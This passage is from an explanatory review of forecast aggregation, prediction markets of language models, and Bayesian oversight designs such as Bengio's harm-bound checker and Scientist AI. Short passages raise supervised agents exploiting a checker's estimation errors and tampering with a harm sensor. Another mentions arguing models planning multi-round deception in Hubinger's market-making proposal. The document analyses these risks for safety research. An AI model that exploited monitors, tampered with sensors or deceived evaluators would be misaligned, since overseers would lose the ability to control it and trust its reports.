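Economic theory predicts that perfectly rational traders would reach the right price in all four cases. In the hardest case, the first two prices should both be 0.5, and the third trader has to work out what those prices rule out. The first trader sees signals 2 and 3. If both were No, the ticket could not pay and the price would go to zero, so a price of 0.5 means that at least one is Yes. The second trader sees signals 1 and 3. If signal 3 were No, this trader would know that signal 2 was Yes and could work out the answer, so a second price of 0.5 means that signal 3 is Yes. The third trader sees that signals 1 and 2 are also Yes, and can sell until the price is zero.

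This is a version of a well-known puzzle about people who must deduce the colour of their own hats. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seems to have recognized it while trading. Their median price was no better than an average of their private beliefs. The much better result for the hard structure overstates how well the models reasoned, because the weaker teams pushed the price of Yes to about 0.75 in both of the last two structures, although the right price was 1 in one and 0 in the other.

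Many markets also failed, which the medians don't show. Galanis counts a market as successful if its final price is within 0.1 of the truth, which happened in 69% of the easy and medium markets and 19% of the very hard ones. In April 2026 he ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The success rate was 81% for easy markets, 100% for medium ones, 51% for hard ones and 17% for very hard ones. Among the very hard markets, the share of prices within 0.1 of the wrong answer fell from 30% to 10%, while the share near 0.5 rose from 38% to 66%. This is an improvement under log loss, since the loss is 0.69 nats at a price of 0.5 and more than 2.3 at a price within 0.1 of the wrong answer, but the stronger models learned no more from the prices than the earlier ones did.

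Allowing the traders to post public comments did not make prices more accurate, even though three honest messages would have settled the question in every structure. The experiment could have detected a change of 0.83 nats in the average log loss, about 7% of its standard deviation, so a large benefit is unlikely. The traders kept much of their information to themselves, with private notes averaging 84 words and public comments 40. They disclosed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible final rounds, even when the prompt made clear that the market would continue.

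Showing the models a summary of past play did not make prices more accurate either. In another 1,728 markets, the prompt included findings from the first set, such as that public comments had made no difference. The traders' comments were less truthful than in the first set. Galanis ran these markets after the first set instead of assigning the summaries at random, so this comparison is weaker than the others, although the model versions were the same.

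Each market settled only one question, so the experiment tests whether traders can learn from prices, but not whether money moves over time to the more accurate traders. That movement of money is how a Kelly market reproduces Bayes' rule.

### Forecasters who follow the trend

Learning from prices can also make a market worse, especially when the price is itself the thing to predict. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a laboratory experiment from 2008 with language models in place of people. Six forecasters predict the price of an asset over 50 periods. The price in each period is

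(average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the value that the dividends justify. The forecasters know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula. They earn more the closer their forecasts are to the price, and nothing if they miss by seven or more.

Saxena and colleagues define a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. They ran the experiment with six copies of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with a setting that turns its step-by-step reasoning on or off. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. Because the runs differed only in this setting, the reasoning caused the bubbles.

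This is probably because reasoning led the model to extrapolate more aggressively. When Saxena and colleagues left reasoning off but told the model to look for quadratic or exponential trends, bubbles formed in about half of 40 runs. Even without reasoning, 90% of the model's copies made systematically biased forecasts.

Some other reasoning models behaved differently. Six copies of Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 throughout. But when Saxena and colleagues put one copy in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it soon abandoned 60 and followed the trend. This was reasonable because if five forecasters predict 120 and one predicts 60, the price is 107.6 and the one who predicted 60 earns nothing. In a market of six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs.

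The Kelly equivalence assumes that beliefs stay fixed, but these forecasters revise their forecasts in response to past prices. A trend-follower goes beyond the price, whereas a fractional Kelly bettor moves only part of the way towards it. Also, unlike in a Kelly market, no outside event settles the bets, and each forecaster has one sixth of the influence on the price regardless of its earnings. The bubbles are therefore no evidence that a market of language models making Kelly bets on rain would go wrong.

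### Copies that make the same mistakes

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a Kelly market by letting traders keep their winnings. Each trader was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B and started with $100. Over 50 questions, the traders bet on which of two answers was true. When a trader's confidence in an answer exceeded the answer's price, the trader staked a fraction of its wealth equal to the difference. At a price of 50 cents, this is half the Kelly stake.

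Ten honest traders picked the right answer 68.0% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy answering alone, a difference within the margin of error. Markets with five to 40 traders all scored between 66.0% and 69.6%.

The copies tended to fail on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.70 between any two copies' errors. If N forecasters' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they are worth about

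N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten traders this is 1.4, and even a million would be worth no more than 1/0.70, or 1.43. Shifting money between such traders cannot help much.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage that makes a model favour the kinds of answers evaluators prefer. They compared Tulu 3 models before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the model with eight billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%, so its copies made fewer mistakes but shared more of them. Between models from different families, the correlation was only 0.40, so ten such models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. All the questions test common misconceptions, which may have raised these correlations.

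### Averages, learned weights and market prices

Averaging several forecasts from the same system can reduce squared loss. Suppose two forecasts of rain are 0.5 and 0.9, and it rains. Their squared losses are 0.25 and 0.01, or 0.13 on average, while the averaged forecast, 0.7, has a loss of 0.09. The reduction always equals the variance of the forecasts, here 0.04. Averaging reduces the error from random differences between forecasts, but not the errors they share. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging a system's repeated forecasts of the same question reduced squared loss sharply as the number of forecasts rose from one to five, and a little more by 15. A supervising agent that investigated disagreements between the forecasts did better than the plain average.

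Averaging different models also helps less than one might hope. *ForecastGym* (2026) compares combinations of four models with the price in a prediction market where the models did not trade.

| Forecast | Average squared loss |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| Mean of the four models | 0.219 |
| Median of the four models | 0.215 |
| Half models' mean, half market price | 0.189 |
| One fifth models' mean, four fifths market price | 0.179 |
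| Market price alone | 0.176 |

The mean and median roughly matched the best model, which is useful when the best model isn't known in advance. Earlier work found that blending a model's forecasts with a human crowd's can outperform both, but here blending the models with the price did not improve on the price alone. The price reflects what outside traders knew, so its low loss does not show that the four models would forecast better by trading with one another.

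In Douven (2026), *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, learned weights worked better than plain averages for combining language models' forecasts. Douven collected forecasts from 15 models on questions from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money. He fitted the weights on 160 questions and tested them on 94 later ones, whose answers became known after all the models' training data ended. A logistic regression, which adds up the weighted forecasts and converts the sum into a probability, had a lower squared loss than each individual model, the mean and the median. A neural network performed about equally well. The models were still much less accurate than the human market.

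These weights differ from those of a Bayesian mixture. Bayes' rule weights each model by its own record, and the mixture's forecast always lies between the models' lowest and highest forecasts. A regression accounts for how the models' errors are related, so it can give weight to a mediocre model that errs on different questions from the rest, and its forecast can be more extreme than any individual model's.

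Past performance can also be misleading when a model has already seen the answers in training. In Douven's data, the large commercial models appeared to have a 35.8% advantage over small ones, but this shrank to 8.9% on the 94 later questions. A method that weighted models by their scores on the older questions would have overweighted the large ones.

A single weight per model ignores that a model may be strong on medicine and weak on law. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, let each model set its own weight on each question by placing a wager. If a model wagers w and its score exceeds a benchmark based on the other models by a, it receives

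w(a − cw),

where c is a constant. If the model expects an advantage of A, its expected payment is highest at w = A/(2c), or at zero if A is negative. With c = 0.5, an expected advantage of 0.2 leads to a wager of 0.2. A model that expects to do worse than the others wagers nothing and becomes a specialist that chooses its own silent rounds. The wager does not affect the incentive to report honestly.

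In the experiments, a small added network took each model's internal state as input and learned from past payments how much to wager. The four models had seven to nine billion parameters each. On four sets of exam-style and research questions and one set of artificial forecasting problems, their combined forecasts were about as good as those of methods with central access to every model's internal state. Luo and colleagues also show that if honest forecasters reinvest their winnings, a version of an older wagering scheme reproduces Bayesian model averaging.

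None of these studies compares a market price set by language models with both a plain average and a performance-weighted average of the same models' forecasts. Dani and colleagues made that comparison using human contestants' football forecasts and found that no method was best in every season. For language models, the evidence favours learned weights over a plain average when there are enough past questions to fit the weights, but it does not show whether a market would do as well.

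### Does one network predict like a mixture?

Markets and averages combine the outputs of several networks, whereas in-context learning happens inside one. A language model given ten days of weather in its prompt can use them to forecast the eleventh without any change to its parameters. Many researchers have suggested that the model is approximately averaging over possible tasks by Bayes' rule.

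Suppose developers train a network on many weather records to predict each day's weather from the days before it. Each record has a daily chance of rain drawn at random from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and its days follow that chance. Log loss is strictly proper, so the network minimizes its expected loss only by giving the correct probability of rain given the days so far. This probability is 0.5 on the first day and 0.62 after one wet day, the same as in the mixture of three forecasters. To minimize its expected loss, the network therefore has to behave like a Bayesian mixture over the three climates, even if nobody has programmed it to.

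This describes a perfectly trained network forecasting records like those in its training data. Real networks may not predict this well. The argument also does not cover unfamiliar kinds of prompts or determine how the network makes its forecasts. A network could count the wet and dry days and look up the answer, without storing a weight for each climate.

Researchers can test the claim without knowing how the network works. If every expert in a mixture treats all days alike, the mixture's forecasts have the martingale property, meaning that the expected value of the next forecast equals the current forecast. A reasoner that expected its forecast to rise should already have raised it. After one wet day, the mixture of three forecasters gives rain a probability of 0.62. Another wet day would raise the forecast to 0.694, and a dry day would lower it to 0.5. By the mixture's own probabilities,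 the expected next forecast is 0.62 × 0.694 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.62.

A language model can fail this test when it continues a record by itself. It might give a 0.62 probability of rain tomorrow but write continuations in which it is raining on 70% of days by a month later, although nothing in the data suggests a change.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) uses such continuations to test models including GPT-4. In an experiment about a fictional disease, the model sees 100 observations and generates 80 continuations of 50 observations each. The order of the original observations changes each time so that the result doesn't depend on any one order. The paper then checks whether the forecasts drift more than they would in 300 sets of continuations from a known Bayesian model. The test is fair only if the model cannot tell its own continuations from the original data.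 The paper finds violations of the martingale property and concludes that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

That conclusion applies to mixtures whose experts treat all observations alike. A mixture that includes experts that predict the climate will become wetter could fail the test and still follow Bayes' rule. The language models are also from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

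Passing the test would not prove that a model is such a mixture either. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 and moves halfway to 1 after each wet day and halfway to 0 after each dry one would pass, because the expected next forecast always equals the current one. But this forecaster gives 0.375 after a wet day followed by a dry one, and 0.625 after the same days in reverse order. The mixture of three forecasters gives 0.5 in both cases.

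## What can be inspected and trusted in each kind of reasoner

A Bayesian mixture, an expert algorithm and a market can all give rain a probability of 0.9, but each produces a different record of how that forecast was computed. Someone deciding whether to rely on the forecast needs to know what can be learned from that record and what guarantee comes with each design.

### Three records behind one forecast

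Suppose a Bayesian mixture contains two weather models: a storm model with weight 0.8 that gives rain a probability of 0.95, and a seasonal model with weight 0.2 that gives it 0.7. The mixture's probability of rain is 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.9. If the models started with equal weights, an inspector can work out that the storm model's total log loss is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, below the seasonal model's. Because both models are complete, the inspector can also compute each one's forecast for next week, or its forecast if tomorrow were dry.

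An expert algorithm that averages forecasts under squared loss, with a learning rate of 1/2, could have the same two weights and make the same forecast. Its weights would mean that the storm model's total squared loss is 2.77 lower than the other model's. They record past losses, and the designer need not believe that either model describes the world.

In a market of Kelly bettors, the storm model would own 80% of the money, which gives an inspector the same information as the Bayesian weights. The traders in logical induction can be harder to interpret because they need not have a forecast. Suppose a market sells tickets on rain at a price r and tickets on no rain at a price d. A frequency trader uses only the fact that 10% of similar days stayed dry, and orders 0.1 − d tickets on no rain. A consistency trader uses only the rule that the two prices should add up to $1, and orders 1 − r −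 d tickets of each kind. Orders for rain tickets balance only if r + d = 1, and orders for no-rain tickets then balance only if d = 0.1. The price of rain is therefore 0.9, even though the consistency trader is the only one that trades rain tickets and it has no information about the weather.

Neither trader trades at these prices, so the day's ledger is empty. To explain the price, the inspector needs the formulas for what each trader would have ordered at other prices. Even then, the 0.9 can't be split into contributions the way the mixture's forecast can. Nothing would determine the price of rain without the consistency trader, and if the frequency trader were missing, any two prices that add up to $1 would balance the market, so the result would depend on which pair the search tried first. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* acknowledges that the way a logical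 inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

### Weights over opaque programs

An expert's weight helps explain a forecast only as far as people understand that expert. If the storm model is a ten-line formula based on air pressure, a weight of 0.8 shows that the forecast depends mainly on air pressure. If the model is a neural network with billions of parameters, the same weight shows only that the network has predicted well so far. A hostile expert that copies an honest one until a chosen day would have an equally good record until then.

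Levine calls an AI system legible to the extent that researchers and engineers can understand how it represents concepts internally. His example is a trading bot that outperforms a human trader, although even its creators cannot say why it is profitable. In a betting market, anyone could look up this bot's wealth and still not know why it trades as it does. Wealth can also be out of date, because a trader may have earned it by exploiting a pricing error that no longer exists.

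An inspector can sometimes find out what an opaque program believes by watching its choices. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that choose well even when someone changes how parts of their environment work. Suppose an agent must choose between two treatments to cure as many patients as possible. The standard treatment cures 30% of patients, and the new one works only for patients with a certain gene. The inspector varies the share of patients with the gene, and the agent switches to the new treatment when that share reaches 40%. The two treatments must look equally good to the agent at that point, so it must believe the new one cures 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of patients with the gene. Richens and Everitt prove that many such tests together reveal an approximate causal model of everything that matters to the agent's goal. However, the inspector must know the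 goal, and the theorem does not show whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

The same test works on a Kelly bettor, which stops buying when the price reaches its belief. It fails on the consistency trader because that trader has no belief about rain. The price at which the trader stops buying rain tickets depends on the price of the other ticket.

### A bound on the probability of harm

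A guarantee about the forecasts is more valuable when nobody can read the experts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives such a guarantee for a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. The checker has a list of theories, which are complete experts that also give a probability of harm for each action. One of the theories is true, but nobody knows which.

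Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. A vote could overrule that member. Using the highest estimate of harm from any member is safe, but a single implausible estimate would then block every action. Bengio and colleagues use Bayesian weights to decide whose estimates count.

Let w be the true theory's prior weight and δ a small probability that the designer chooses. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δw, however long the data continue. (The proof is the one about a gambler at fair odds that Cohen and colleagues used for their imitator.) Two bounds follow. If h is the probability of harm under the true theory, then

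h = (true theory's weight × h) / (true theory's weight).

The numerator is at most the largest value of weight times probability of harm for any theory on the list, and the denominator is at least δw. Their ratio gives a weak bound on h. To get a stronger bound, the checker drops low-weight theories by the imitator's rule, with the same threshold α. If α is below δw, the checker keeps the true theory, so h cannot exceed the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps.

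Suppose there are three theories with equal prior weights, and δ is 0.05.

| Theory | Current weight | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The ordinary Bayesian forecast of harm is the weighted average, 0.0077, which does not limit the risk under the true theory. Here δw is 0.0167, so the weak bound is 0.005/0.0167, or 0.30. With α just below 0.0167, the checker drops theory C, and the stronger bound is 0.02. The 95% probability covers the whole run of data and applies before any of it arrives, so it isn't the probability that the bound is correct on one particular day.

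As with the imitator, the true theory must be on the list, and the designer needs a lower bound on its prior weight. Longer lists make the checker more cautious. With a million equally weighted theories, δw is 5 × 10⁻⁸, so a theory with a weight of one in ten million could still block an action.

Bengio and colleagues also give a bound that does not require knowing w, for independent observations from a fixed source. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight. The checker then picks the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm. The true theory has at least as much weight as the one picked, but its product is no larger, so its probability of harm cannot be higher. The theorem gives no estimate of how much data is enough, and it does not cover an agent that chooses its own actions, because that agent's observations are not independent.

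The experiment tested the bounds in a simulated game of up to 25 rounds. An agent learns which of ten slot machines pay well, but any payout above a set limit causes an explosion that ends the game. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so the stronger bound guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. The checker rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, which kept both explosions and rewards low. As α approached 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a checker that used the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the bound balances safety and reward better than plain averaging.

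Data alone may not settle what counts as harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records harm. Both make the same predictions while the sensor works, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If someone tampers with the sensor, the data shift weight toward the wrong theory. With a small enough α, the checker very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the checker can block the first attempt to tamper.

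Bengio and colleagues list further obstacles to practical use. A theory that covers everything relevant to an action is too large to compute with, so they would like bounds that need only partial explanations. A neural network that estimates the weights will make errors, and the agent under supervision may learn to exploit those errors.

### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which also has Bengio as first author, describes the state of the Scientist AI programme as of July 2026. Scientist AI is a design for a system that forecasts without goals of its own. Its central component, the Predictor, is a neural network trained to approximate Bayesian probabilities for statements in ordinary language.

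Before training, another program rewrites the source texts to separate facts from claims. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's announcement that its product is safe becomes evidence that the company made the announcement on a certain date. The Predictor still has to estimate whether the product is safe. The rewriting is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people, including their goals and deceptions. Training must also never reward a version of the Predictor for the effects its forecasts have on the world.

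This design gives an inspector stated reasons for a forecast, which weights over opaque programs do not. The Explainer component proposes intermediate statements, and the Predictor gives each a probability. For a 0.9 chance of rain, the statement might be that a storm front will arrive by noon, with a probability of 0.9. If the Predictor gives rain a probability of 0.96 with the front and 0.36 without it, the forecast is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.9. The inspector can question each number, and training penalizes explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. According to the paper, this does not fully solve the problem, because the network could hold beliefs that it cannot express in words.

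A guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without the system's answer, and withholds the answer if the natural logarithm of their ratio exceeds a threshold. If the probability of harm is 0.01 with the answer and 0.001 without it, the logarithm is 2.3. The guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimate, which corresponds to the average of 0.0077 in the earlier example, not the cautious bound of 0.02.

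The main theorem concerns the training process. It limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would cause a specified harm too often despite the guardrail. This probability is at most

C × R.

R and C both depend on grouping all possible Predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction of any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

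*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors for their consequences. The theorem assumes both claims, so its guarantee is only as reliable as these arguments. The paper specifies what the program that rewrites the texts must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm. The theorem also measures harm by the Bayesian probabilities themselves, so it gives no protection against a hazard that the data do not reveal. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, or interactions among several Predictors. *AI Safety* therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls.

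### Whether a logical inductor can trust itself

Logical inductors have a different kind of guarantee, which does not require any trader to have a true model of the world. A logical inductor's current price for a sentence approaches its current expectation of the price it will set later. This martingale property isn't enough for trust, because a reasoner can satisfy it while expecting its later prices to be wrong. Suppose a reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 0.5 and expects to finish the relevant calculation next month, then set the price to 0 if the sentence is true and to 1 if it is false. Its expected future price is still 0.5, the same as its current price.

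The self-trust theorem rules this out. Let φₙ be a sentence that a fast program can write down for each day n, and let "later" be some chosen future day. Roughly, for any probability p, the prices on day n come to satisfy

price of "φₙ is true and its later price is above p" ≥ p × price of "its later price is above p",

with an error that approaches zero as n grows. If the reasoner gives a probability of 0.5 to its later price being above 0.9, it must give at least about 0.45 to the sentence being true as well. The perverse reasoner would give this combination a probability of zero. In other words, if a logical inductor learned that it would later be at least 90% sure of something, it would already be about 90% sure.

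The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a gradual test that gives 0 at p or below and rises to 1 over a small interval. A sharp test would make the inequality fail for sentences such as "my later price for this sentence will be below 0.5", because anyone who learned that the later price would be above 0.5 would know that the sentence was false. The later price settles extremely close to 0.5, so the gradual test gives it a value near 0.

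Self-trust relates a reasoner's present prices to its future prices, and it gives people no direct reason to trust either. The theorem covers only the future prices that the algorithm defines mathematically, so it does not apply to what a computer running the algorithm will print after a hardware fault or an attack.

Calibration is more useful to an outsider because it compares prices with the truth, but it is easy to fake. Suppose a reasoner has priced 100 sentences at 0.8 and only 70 were true. It could raise the frequency to 120 out of 150, exactly 80%, by also pricing 50 obvious truths at 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property. Suppose a fast program selects infinitely many of the sentences, perhaps by a rule that depends continuously on the prices. If the average difference between price and truth value among the selected sentences converges, it converges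 to zero. A program that selected only the obvious truths would therefore reveal that they were underpriced.

The mixture of three rain forecasters lacks this protection, since its forecast settles at 0.8 when the true chance of rain is 0.7. In a logical inductor's market, a trader could sell rain tickets at 80 cents and gain 10 cents on average from each, so the error could not last.

All of these results describe the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues write that prices become accurate "in a timely manner", but their definition sets no limit on how many days this may take. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so the criterion does not guarantee that today's price of 0.9 is accurate. The stronger harm bound applies from the first day, but only if the true theory is on the list.

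### Correcting a reasoner

People may also want to correct a forecast they don't trust. Standard Bayesian updating requires the reasoner to learn some statement for certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that rational beliefs can change without a certain observation, a position he called radical probabilism.

Suppose a meteorologist decides that the storm front in the earlier example has only an even chance of arriving. The reasoner can lower that probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and leave the chance of rain at 0.96 with the front and 0.36 without it. The probability of rain becomes 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.66.

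Uncertain evidence of this kind is called soft evidence, and people can state it as a ratio that multiplies the odds. The meteorologist has moved the odds of a front from 9:1 to 1:1, a ratio of 1:9. If a colleague has independent evidence that favours the front by 2:1, the odds become 2:1 and the forecast of rain becomes 0.76. Multiplying the ratios gives the same result in either order, but if each person set the probability directly, the last report would override the earlier one.

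Soft evidence could let a teacher correct an AI system on any question, including abstract ones such as whether a type of argument is reliable. The universal mixture cannot receive such a correction directly. It treats the teacher's words as more symbols to predict, and a program can predict those words well whether or not the teacher is right.

A Bayesian can reply that the teacher's comment is itself something the reasoner observes with certainty. If the reasoner knows how often the teacher makes such comments when they are true and when they are false, ordinary updating gives the same answer as treating the comment as soft evidence. This works well for a weather report, but less well when people change their beliefs because they have thought for longer, since nobody can list in advance the thoughts they might have and how likely each would be.

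Scientist AI, which takes the Bayesian approach, would record that the teacher made a claim, then estimate whether the claim is true. This limits the damage from a mistaken or hostile teacher, but the system may also explain away a correct claim. Soft evidence has the opposite weakness, because it moves the forecast whether or not the teacher is right.

A market can handle both problems by making the teacher a trader. In logical induction, the theorem prover already resembles a trader with unlimited money that buys every proved sentence at $1. A teacher could have a limited budget, so that it can push a price only part of the way to $1. Suppose the teacher buys tickets on a sentence and raises its price from 40 to 70 cents. For traders who bought at 40 cents, the teacher's purchase is evidence that they were right. The same purchase is also a prediction, because the teacher loses money if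 someone later disproves the sentence. A teacher who is often wrong therefore loses influence over prices.

Unlimited money would be safe for the theorem prover, because it never changes its mind, but not for a teacher who does. If the teacher bought tickets at 70 cents one day and sold them at 40 the next, other traders could gain 30 cents a ticket each time.

This method and Bayesian mixtures both lack a foundation on questions that neither proof nor observation can settle, such as many in ethics. In arithmetic, the theorem prover corrects a market's bad intuitions whenever it finds a proof. Without proof or observation, two markets that start with different traders and teachers could settle on different prices forever, with only their starting intuitions to support either result. In a Bayesian mixture, two hypotheses that make the same predictions about all possible data keep the ratio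 of their prior weights forever, as the theories of harm and recorded harm do while the sensor works. In either design, the people who choose the starting weights or the teachers' budgets permanently influence the answers to such questions.

### Training by market making

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed training language models with a market-like process. A forecasting model predicts how probable a person will consider a claim after reading a series of arguments. An arguing model then writes an argument and receives a reward based on how far the argument moves the forecast. After several rounds, the person gives a final probability, and the forecasting model learns from its error.

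Suppose the forecast starts at 0.9, and the arguing model points out a flaw that lowers it to 0.4. If the person ends up at 0.4, the forecasting model should learn to start there on similar questions. If training succeeds completely, the forecast already takes every available argument into account, so none can move it. The forecast is then the person's opinion after hearing every argument that would matter.

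For safety, each model is meant to have goals only for its current step. The forecasting model would then have no incentive to steer the conversation, and the arguing model would have no incentive to plan a deception over several rounds. But rewarding a model one step at a time does not guarantee that it will learn only short-term goals, so developers would still have to check for longer-term ones.

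The process also trains the model to predict what a person would believe, which may not be true. If a false argument is persuasive and nobody can produce an equally persuasive rebuttal, a perfectly trained forecasting model will adopt the false conclusion. In the rain market, the weather eventually exposes such an error. Here the person's final opinion settles the bet, so nothing in the training reveals the error.
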